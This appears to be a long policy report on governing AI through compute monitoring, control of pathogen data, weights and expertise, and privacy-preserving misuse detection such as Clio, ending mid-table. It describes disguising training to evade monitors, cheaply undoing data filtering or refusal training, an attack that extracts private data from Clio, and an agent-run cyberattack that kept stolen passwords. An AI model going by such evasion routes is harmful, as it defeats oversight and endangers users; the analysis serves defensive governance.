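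Suppose a cloud company runs 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are hidden training, and its classifier matches Rahman and Tajdari's rates, catching 98.9% of hidden training jobs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of harmless ones. It would flag about 99 hidden training jobs and about 3,060 harmless jobs, so only about 3% of its alerts would be correct. If disguising the training cut recall to 43%, that share would fall to 1.4%.

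In the experiment itself, 97% of the alerts were right, because well over half of the runs were training.

A provider can improve these odds by first checking the jobs that use the most compute, much as legal compute thresholds do. Suppose 50 of the 100 hidden runs are among the 1,000 largest jobs. The classifier would catch about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 29 other jobs, so 63% of the alerts would be correct. But the provider would not check the other 50 hidden runs.

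### Repeated readings and follow-up

Taking several readings should help too. If the company required three alerts in a row, and the errors were independent, only 0.0306³ of the harmless jobs would trigger all three, or about three jobs in total. The company would still catch 100 × 0.989³, or about 97, of the hidden runs.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless job that resembles training in one check will probably resemble it a minute later. If 1% of harmless jobs always look like training, about 1,000 false alarms remain however often the company checks, and only 9% of the alerts are correct.

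In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter that measured the power of a whole data centre only twice a second. From five minutes of readings, their software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93% to 267%.

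If a monitor could match the full-day rates on the company's 100,000 jobs, it would catch 87 hidden runs and raise about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of its alerts would be right. But nobody has tested the method on a real data centre, and other kinds of work can also produce the regular cycle in the power supply that it detects.

Kimpson's own experiment used real recordings and needed no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what a chip will do, the inspector records that work, and software flags anything that looks different. The software raised an alarm when three of five overlapping windows looked unfamiliar. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

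The chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and ran inference for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate in normal use is uncertain. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 false alarms a day at a site with 10,000 chips. An inspector could ignore alarms from isolated chips, because a large training run would trigger many at once.

An alarm in Kimpson's system shows only that the work was undeclared. The operator may have made a mistake or switched to a harmless program. Kimpson compares this to nuclear safeguards, where an anomaly starts an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation. The inspector could ask for an explanation, visit the site or rerun the declared job to see whether it produces the same trace.

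A lack of alarms can also be misleading. With less complete recordings of the declared work, one version of the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Inspectors would therefore need to run known training occasionally to check that the monitor still reacts. That training should closely resemble declared work, since the monitor may catch an obvious example but miss subtler ones.

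### Counting operations on the chip

Power is a poor measure of how much a chip has calculated, because the energy used per operation varies with the data and the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work could go undetected on an Nvidia A100 even if its power were measured perfectly. In the worst case, this was 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, a figure that can exceed 100% because the chip runs faster in some formats than in others. It fell to about 6% if inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions.

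Laws that set thresholds in FLOPs would therefore work better with a meter inside the chip that counts operations directly. Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of small security circuits, spread across the chip, each control a piece of essential logic and keep a running allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker could not defeat the system at a single point, but no protective case surrounds the circuits.
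- A separate processor in a sealed case monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It can erase its secret keys if someone opens the case. This is easier to protect, but a single flaw could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- The maker adapts counters that the chip already has. The H100 counts its floating-point operations, for example. This is the cheapest design and the easiest to tamper with, because engineers built the counters for finding faults.

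### Licences that run out

A meter can also enforce a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which each chip has a budget of operations and needs a new licence when the budget runs out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) sets out how the security circuits could handle renewal:

1. A circuit generates a new random number, and the chip's owner passes it to the licensing authority.
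2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance. The owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the next request will contain a different number.
4. If the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops its part of the chip from working.

The owner can carry these messages, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Ansari cites a less severe version in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance.

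A chip that averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs about 10^21 in 30 days. If each licence covered that amount, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use up 100,000 licences, which the authority would almost certainly notice. But fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use about 4% of one licence.

Renewal could also depend on whether the owner discloses how the chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an option in which chips send inspectors records of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation comes back. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has could then compare the records with the site's total capacity. If 1,000 chips ran all month but the records covered only 700 chips' worth of work, the operator would have to explain the rest.

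Many plans for an AI treaty rely on such hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which four include checks built into chips, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing.

### How close the technology is

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" that it is plausible but has no working prototype. These are some of the ratings:

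| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperative users, near-term against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for finding heavy computing, near-term for identifying AI |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
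| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature and predate the 2026 classification experiments described above. Those experiments support the distinction between cooperative users and evaders, because disguise clearly reduced detection but did not eliminate it.

Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. If work started now, enough chips would therefore have them between about 2032 and 2034. Chips sold before the mechanisms are developed would have no meter. Imposing such designs is possible because chipmaking is concentrated in a few countries, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by 2032 or last until about 2036.

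### Whether anyone can trust the readings

Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can alter the chip's readings or send false ones. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because a customer who rents a chip normally doesn't control the software that reads its sensors. It is much less so when a regulator monitors a company or state that owns its chips. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues warn that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips, and even the H100 has no sealed record of its use.

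Monfared and colleagues tested a partial substitute in which a server sends the chip a demanding puzzle at an unpredictable time and measures how long the answer takes. A chip busy with other work should answer late. The delay gives a clue about how busy the chip is but doesn't prove why the answer was late, and the puzzles use power and computing time.

Meters and licences need similar protection, but how much depends on the opponent. Ansari thinks existing security techniques could, in principle, deal with companies that want to avoid fees or paperwork. A well-funded criminal group might physically attack selected chips. A state could take individual chips apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari does not expect any chip to be tamper-proof, and therefore argues for hardware on which tampering leaves evidence, backed by inspections. A back door inserted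 during manufacture would be a more serious threat, because it could affect a whole production run.

Inspectors also have to know that the chips exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By their count, hundreds of thousands to millions of advanced chips have no known owner.

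### Why an alarm is not evidence of misuse

A model that designs toxins and one that designs medicines may have the same size and architecture, and training them would then produce much the same readings. An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone has produced a working model, since Kimpson's monitor reacted just as strongly to a training run that discarded every update.

Most training is also legal, so detecting it matters only if the training breaks a rule or contradicts something the customer has said. If the group renting chips to train a dangerous model tells its cloud company that it is running a chatbot, a classifier could expose the lie. But if the group says it is training a model to predict crop yields, the readings will appear to confirm its story.

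Inference is even harder to judge from the outside, because chips writing scam messages do the same kind of arithmetic as chips writing business letters. Inference is also becoming more important, and Ansari expects it to become harder to distinguish from training. *Beyond Training* (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for governing inference and finds that commercial platforms already have many useful tools. These tools cover less when a capable user refuses to cooperate or runs the model locally. A state agency using its own chips to identify likely dissidents could produce the same power trace as a company sorting customer complaints.

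## Monitoring data, model weights, code and expertise

Regulators could try to monitor data, model weights, code and expertise, not only compute. A model that designs toxins may use power in the same pattern as one that designs medicines, but the two learn from different data, and both need people who understand the work. How well each input suits monitoring depends on whether people can count, copy, withhold or trace it.

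### Graded access to hazardous data

Most training data is already beyond control, because so many computers hold copies of the web pages that language models learn from. Some biological data is easier to control, because producing it takes a laboratory, money and skilled staff. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for new data about pathogens. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls in principle at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

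| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or evade detection | Verified users with hardware keys |
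| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural ones | Pre-screening and the closest monitoring |

Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how mutations help a human virus evade antibodies, which would be level 3. The proposal would work roughly like this:

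1. Before collecting anything, the head of the laboratory classifies the data under rules from an independent Pathogen Data Board. A committee reviews the classification by a fixed deadline, and the laboratory can appeal.
2. The data go into a trusted research environment, an isolated computer system with no inbound internet connection.
3. An outside scientist who wants to use them proves who she is, gets approval for a stated project and sends her code to the data. She never receives a copy.
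4. Staff check the results before they leave. If she trains a model on highly hazardous data, its weights stay inside.

Health researchers in England already use patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY, though not for large AI training runs. Such training runs would need secure computing on a scale that few laboratories can afford, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for it.

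At the lower levels, where scientists can take copies away, a provider could try to trace leaks with watermarks. DNA can encode most of a protein's building blocks in several ways, so each recipient could get a copy with a different pattern of harmless substitutions. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that such marks do not reliably survive editing. Translating the DNA into a protein sequence, the form that protein models learn from, would erase this kind of mark completely.

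The framework does not apply to existing data. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that this matters less than it seems, because laboratories have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need. It also argues that trying to remove data that is already public would probably be futile. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) similarly stresses that nobody can recall high-risk data once it reaches the open web.

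The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also warns that keeping large amounts of biological data out of AI training is impractical and more likely to hinder research. Bloomfield and colleagues want narrow limits, but their level 1 may not be narrow, since it would cover new sequences from every virus that infects an animal or plant.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a harder case. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, when China had reported only a few dozen cases, and vaccine designers started work within days. An official would have had to recognise a significant outbreak almost at once to avoid delaying that work.

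### Leaving the data out of a model

A developer can also exclude hazardous data from training, as the makers of two open-weight biological models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, did with many viral sequences. They had few alternatives because such models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026).

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well exclusion works. They trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all the data and some without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their likely effect on a protein, and the researchers compared these rankings with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement and 0 meant none.

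For the largest model, leaving out viral proteins cut the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and hardly changed the score on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models, which is encouraging. However, more than half of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, one of the most familiar pandemic threats, the score fell by only 0.018, so the exclusion had almost no effect there on this test.

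Undoing the filtering was also cheap. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences until they matched the unfiltered versions. For the largest model, the most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. It used at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute in the original training. The fine-tuning compute is also about a four-thousandth of the 10^23 threshold that President Biden's order set for biological models, so such a threshold would not cover it.

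The result is similar for language models. Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment in which restoring the excluded knowledge to a model with 6.9 billion weights took up to 305 million tokens of further training, which they estimate cost less than $100. Excluding knowledge from the training data is still much harder to undo than training a finished model to refuse, which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can reverse.

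Those prices apply only if the attacker has the missing data and knows how to use it. The viral proteins in the ESM-2 experiment came from a public database, so obtaining them would not have been an obstacle. New measurements at levels 3 and 4 might be harder to obtain, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that securing them would make it safer to publish models openly. Exclusion and graded access therefore depend on each other. Both would achieve less if models could learn the dangerous skills from public sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness that way.

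Another technique concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users, which requires someone to decide whom to trust. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions models refuse, recommends giving verified scientists access to some sensitive material, but notes that no one has systematically deployed such verification for AI biosecurity.

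### Why one copy of the weights is enough

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Training it may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, but the weights fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection can send them in about 19 minutes. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can count the copies and log who accesses them. After a single leak or publication, the developer can no longer track every copy, because anyone who has one can make more that work just as well.

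Download records show little after that point. A hosting site can log an account, an internet address and a time, but download counts don't reveal how many machines run a model, because one download may supply a thousand machines and an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly. People also modify the models and publish their versions. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the site Hugging Face alone.

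A licence that forbids harmful uses may restrain a company with lawyers, but a developer cannot enforce it against a fraud group it cannot identify. Many licences do not forbid harmful uses at all. For example, DeepSeek published V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

The United States briefly had an export control on weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send them to most of the world. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best open model, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

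The control was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the chip rule of 19 November 2026 then removed 4E091. The control would have relied heavily on developers to apply for licences, since customs officers cannot see weights crossing a border in encrypted internet traffic. The government can still restrict access to closed models without it, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to keep foreigners from accessing Mythos and Fable.

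### China's draft controls on code and know-how

Code is as easy to copy as weights. Methods are even harder to contain, because a competitor who knows that something can be done can often work out how to do it. Anderljung and Hazell expect limits on algorithmic insights to be blunt. They suggest that researchers withhold some discoveries and, in extreme cases, that governments issue secrecy orders on patents.

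China is attempting broader controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) explains that the catalogue has two parts, a list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of technologies whose export is restricted.

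The draft would prohibit exports of software that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and of models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive data category. It would restrict exports of tools that help find software vulnerabilities. It would also restrict any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Agents have separate criteria, such as the ability to coordinate 60 or more agents at once.

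Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, while the public consultation ran until 15 November. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes a consultant who says the requirement covers even exports already under way. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered successfully within days.

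The exemptions are wide. Foreigners can keep using Chinese models through apps and websites, new open-source releases get automatic licences, and the rules don't cover anything already public. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) applies the rules to particular models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0 does not qualify for the exemption for public technology, because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is in the top ten, is exempt because its weights are already public.

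*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its reasons for the draft. The draft's priorities are nearly the reverse of what that aim requires, because it is strictest with closed technology, which the owner can still supervise, and most lenient with published models, which any criminal can download. It makes more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese technology, though registration will at least give officials a record of who transfers what.

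荣 traces the draft partly to the case of Manus, a company that built a popular AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus called it off in August. A government can block a sale because a sale has named parties and a contract, but the engineers had already been in Singapore for months when China prohibited this one.

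### Watching people

Governments can count AI researchers through visas, jobs and publications, but they cannot measure skill. They cannot confiscate it either, so controls on expertise have to restrict people. In May 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers whom officials linked to China's programme for giving its military access to civilian technology. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by that September. Such screening relies mainly on where applicants have studied or worked, which is weak evidence of what any one of them intends. Its benefits are difficult to measure because a refused student may learn the same things in another country.

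The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

Research-security rules are milder. Since 2021, American policy has required scientists with federal grants to disclose foreign jobs and funding, which helps universities spot conflicts of interest. But enforcement has caused harm. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted several academics over undisclosed ties to China. It charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and dropped the case a year later.

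Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. A policy meant to keep expertise from China partly defeats its purpose if it persuades experts to move there.

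None of this would hinder the stalker or the fraud group, who need no rare skills. AI is also reducing the expertise an attacker needs.

### How the inputs compare

| Input | Counting it | Copying it | Withholding it | Tracing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips and operations | Requires a chip factory | Possible through chip makers and cloud companies | Sales records and location checks |
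| New pathogen data | Possible, but volume is a poor guide to danger | Easy with access, otherwise requires a laboratory | Possible until publication | Access logs; watermarks are unreliable |
| Model weights | Possible on the developer's servers only | Takes minutes | Possible until the first leak or release | First download at best |
| Code and methods | No useful unit | Easy, and others can rediscover them | Possible for a short time | Rarely possible |
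| Expertise | People, but not skill | Slow, through teaching | Only by restricting people | Jobs, travel and publications |

New pathogen data comes closest to compute, because few organisations can produce it and they can secure it before anyone else has a copy.

### The case for open release

Many researchers and companies still think developers should publish weights. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was then publishing its best models and had a commercial interest in doing so, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that openness stops a few companies from holding all the power. He also expected that wide access would let large institutions keep smaller bad actors in check, and that hostile states would steal closed models anyway.

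Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital can use one to process its notes privately, and a security team can use one to test its own network without asking a foreign company's permission. Restrictions on open release also have to be international to work. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that four of the five best open-weight models are Chinese, and that their developers publish them to win customers for cloud and support services. An American ban on open release would remove American alternatives while leaving those models available.

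Supporters of restricted access reply that access helps defenders only if they can act on what they learn. A company can repair a software flaw in days, so in cybersecurity a few months of restricted access may be enough if defenders get the model first, as Anthropic arranged for Mythos. A new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute, and a biological model published too early cannot be withdrawn. The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, because under any restriction someone must decide who gets access. Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit that power with clear rules, deadlines and appeals to a neutral body.

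For most models, the argument for openness seems stronger than the argument for restricting access, especially when a rival is about to publish something equivalent. The argument for openness is weakest for new data on what makes a virus more dangerous, because few defenders need their own copy and they can still use the data in a secure research environment.

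## Monitoring use without exposing private data

Judging whether a customer is training a dangerous model requires looking at the training data or testing what the model can do. A cloud company often can't do either, because its customers can encrypt their data with keys the company doesn't hold and run their work in secure enclaves. A government could try to force the company to provide access to its customers' protected data and work, or it could rely on facts that a monitor can check without that access.

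### What American law allows

In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Lu (2025) argues that the US government can probably demand usage figures from cloud companies but may not be able to demand content. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell encryption and enclaves and promise to limit their own access to customers' data. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule of January 2024 did not explain how a company should determine whether a foreign customer's model could help with cyberattacks, and finding out might have required inspecting the customer's data.

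The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a company that searches its own servers for its own reasons, but it does apply to a company that searches mainly to help the government, because that company counts as the government's agent. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would have passed this test, because it would have required companies to report what they already knew, not to search for more. A duty to inspect training data would be more doubtful, because companies apparently don't do this now and would struggle to claim a business reason for starting.

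Much then depends on whether the customer can reasonably expect privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and payment details the same way. Encrypted content is more like the inside of a locked briefcase, and at least one lower court has made a similar comparison. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagreed in 2001, arguing that encryption resembles writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from translating a text. The reply is that nobody can guess a good key the way anyone can learn a language. The Supreme Court has since also protected the contents of mobile phones and records of their locations. No court has settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud.

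Lu's other argument is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Courts usually allow the government to require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the size of a training run. They might be stricter about a requirement to give an opinion on whether a model could serve malicious purposes. Lu thinks a requirement to write decryption software would be even harder to defend, because courts have treated some computer code as speech and the company would have to contradict its own promises to customers.

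This argument seems weaker than the one about searches. Critics reply that code expresses nothing if it only performs a function. The best chance of a ruling on the question came in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get past the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the dispute.

### Precedents from banks and child-abuse reporting

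Companies in other fields already report on their customers. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, de Mello Barreto (2025) draws on two American laws to argue that the government could require some monitoring of AI users.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes banks record their customers' identities and transactions and report transactions above set amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, noting that the government still needed legal process to get the records, that the duties covered specific kinds of transaction, and that the records had a clear link to fighting crime. A second law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not require them to search for it. Federal appeals courts have upheld it for that reason, with one explaining that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

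If a company only has to report the abuse it finds, it can avoid that duty by not looking. Meta reports abuse images it finds on public Facebook feeds, but it can't find them in WhatsApp messages, which it encrypts by default. An AI company could similarly avoid finding misuse by moving its models onto users' own devices. A duty to keep records would partly solve this problem, but people tell chatbots things they would never reveal in a bank transfer. De Mello Barreto therefore thinks courts might demand stronger safeguards than they did for banks, and might reject blanket monitoring.

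The two writers disagree less than they seem to, because they have different companies in mind. A chatbot provider normally receives prompts as readable text, so a reporting law would require it to pass on information it can already see. A cloud company whose customers hold the encryption keys would have to build a new way to see what those customers are doing, so the bank precedent fits the chatbot provider much better.

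### How Clio summarises conversations

A chatbot provider that can read everything still has a practical problem, since its users send millions of messages a day and would not want its staff to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its model Claude in bulk. Suppose that Ruth Calder, the island vet, asks Claude how to sedate an injured seal. Clio would handle her conversation roughly as follows:

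1. **Summarise.** A small model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. The answer might be "asks for advice on sedating a wild animal".
2. **Cluster.** Software turns each summary into an embedding and groups the summaries that are closest in meaning.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If only Ruth and two others had asked about seals, nobody would see that cluster.
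4. **Describe.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Review.** A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information, including details that would identify a small village or business.

An analyst might then see a cluster called "Give advice on treating animals" and its size, but not Ruth's question. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

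Researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category. On a second set about harmful topics, it got 84% right, partly because the models tended to avoid writing or discussing such material. To test privacy, the researchers ran 5,000 real conversations through Clio and found no private information in the final clusters.

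### What Clio has caught

Clio helps against misuse mainly by finding patterns that aren't visible in individual conversations. In one case, a large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. It also removed a network of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to produce sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. A fraud group that sends thousands of similar requests for business letters might stand out in the same way.

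Clio also exposed mistakes by Anthropic's existing misuse detectors. The detectors had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They had also wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and in a cluster of role-play with sensitive themes, they flagged only 31% of the conversations.

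Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A stalker's questions about one victim, or a lone person's questions about a pathogen, would not form a cluster. To find such cases, a provider needs other detectors that examine each conversation separately.

The privacy protections also change when Anthropic is looking for misuse. It omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final review, and it can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff may then read the flagged conversations before deciding what to do, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone. Some of this is unavoidable, since Anthropic must identify an account to close it. But the reassuring privacy tests cover Clio's use in research, and they provide much less evidence about privacy when it is used to find misuse.

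### Tests by outsiders

In 2026, Anthropic gave three outside research groups the results of studies the groups had designed, each covering about 250,000 Claude conversations. By then it had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the groups never saw the conversations. Some clusters in the results showed people breaking Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic passes such findings to its safety team.

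Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic asked a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London to attack them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the testers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially in future studies.

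Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a very different result in *CLIOPATRA*, a more hostile test in which they attacked their own copy of Clio, filled with real public chats and artificial medical ones. Knowing only a patient's age, sex and one symptom, they extracted the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and almost every answer they gave was correct. Clio's automated privacy review missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats when the collection was larger.

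The attack requires someone to plant conversations in the collection that Clio analyses. Anthropic considers this possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because an outsider would not know when a study was running or what it was about, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may well know the study's design, and that the audit should have assumed a stronger attacker. The two results can both be right, since the Imperial team showed that published clusters are hard to exploit afterwards, while the attack showed that the protection depends heavily on keeping hostile conversations out.

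### Formal guarantees and their limits

Clio relies on language models to leave out private details when told to. *Urania* (2025) describes a system from Google that does not rely on this. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, and a language model picks keywords from them. The system then adds noise to the keyword counts and releases only the keywords that are common enough. The summaries are based on these keywords, so a name that appears in one conversation should not reach them, even if the model fails to remove it.

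In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people had asked Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They described about 800 clusters of conversations without looking at any pictures or prompts. The total epsilon was at most 0.04, which is very strict, but the guarantee seems to cover individual conversations rather than individual people.

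The same guarantee stops the system from catching individuals. If one conversation contained a plan to make a toxin, the published results would have to be almost equally likely with or without it. Even if Google used the whole privacy budget of 0.04 on one count, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 35 (√2/0.04). A spam network with 5,000 conversations would still be obvious, but the noise would hide five people asking about the same pathogen. A provider can use such a system to learn what kinds of misuse are growing, but has to find the people responsible by a less private method.

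### Identity checks for sensitive requests

A provider can reduce the monitoring it needs by restricting the few capabilities that worry it most. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a day, and 10,000 of them involve hazardous virology. If the provider refuses such requests from anyone it has not verified, it can concentrate its checks on the verified scientists, who account for at most 0.1% of conversations. Software still has to read every prompt to identify sensitive requests, but people with ordinary requests, such as for a cooking recipe, don't have to submit identity documents.

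An AI provider could verify that its users are scientists without learning their names. A university or professional body could check a virologist's passport and employment, then issue a digital credential showing only that she is a verified virologist. The provider would see the credential, and the issuer would reveal her name only under a court order. A breach at the provider would then not expose her name, but a careless issuer still could. If she lends or loses the credential, someone else can use it.

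### Services that keep no records

Many businesses want their AI provider to delete their prompts and the model's answers as soon as it has handled each request, which the industry calls zero data retention. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't compare it with earlier ones. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. An AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Each step of such an attack may look harmless, so a provider that screens each request separately could miss it.

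Anthropic first responded to this problem by keeping more data. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from 9 June 2026 it stored all prompts to and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI instead kept offering zero retention and, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal instead of the conversations.

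In November, Anthropic moved towards the same design. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Under the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer encrypts the stored conversations with its own keys and lets software examine them. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it writes a report that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates.

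| Service | Where prompts and answers stay | Who can examine them on the provider's side |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's most capable models, under the June 2026 rule | With the provider for 30 days | Anthropic, for safety reviews |
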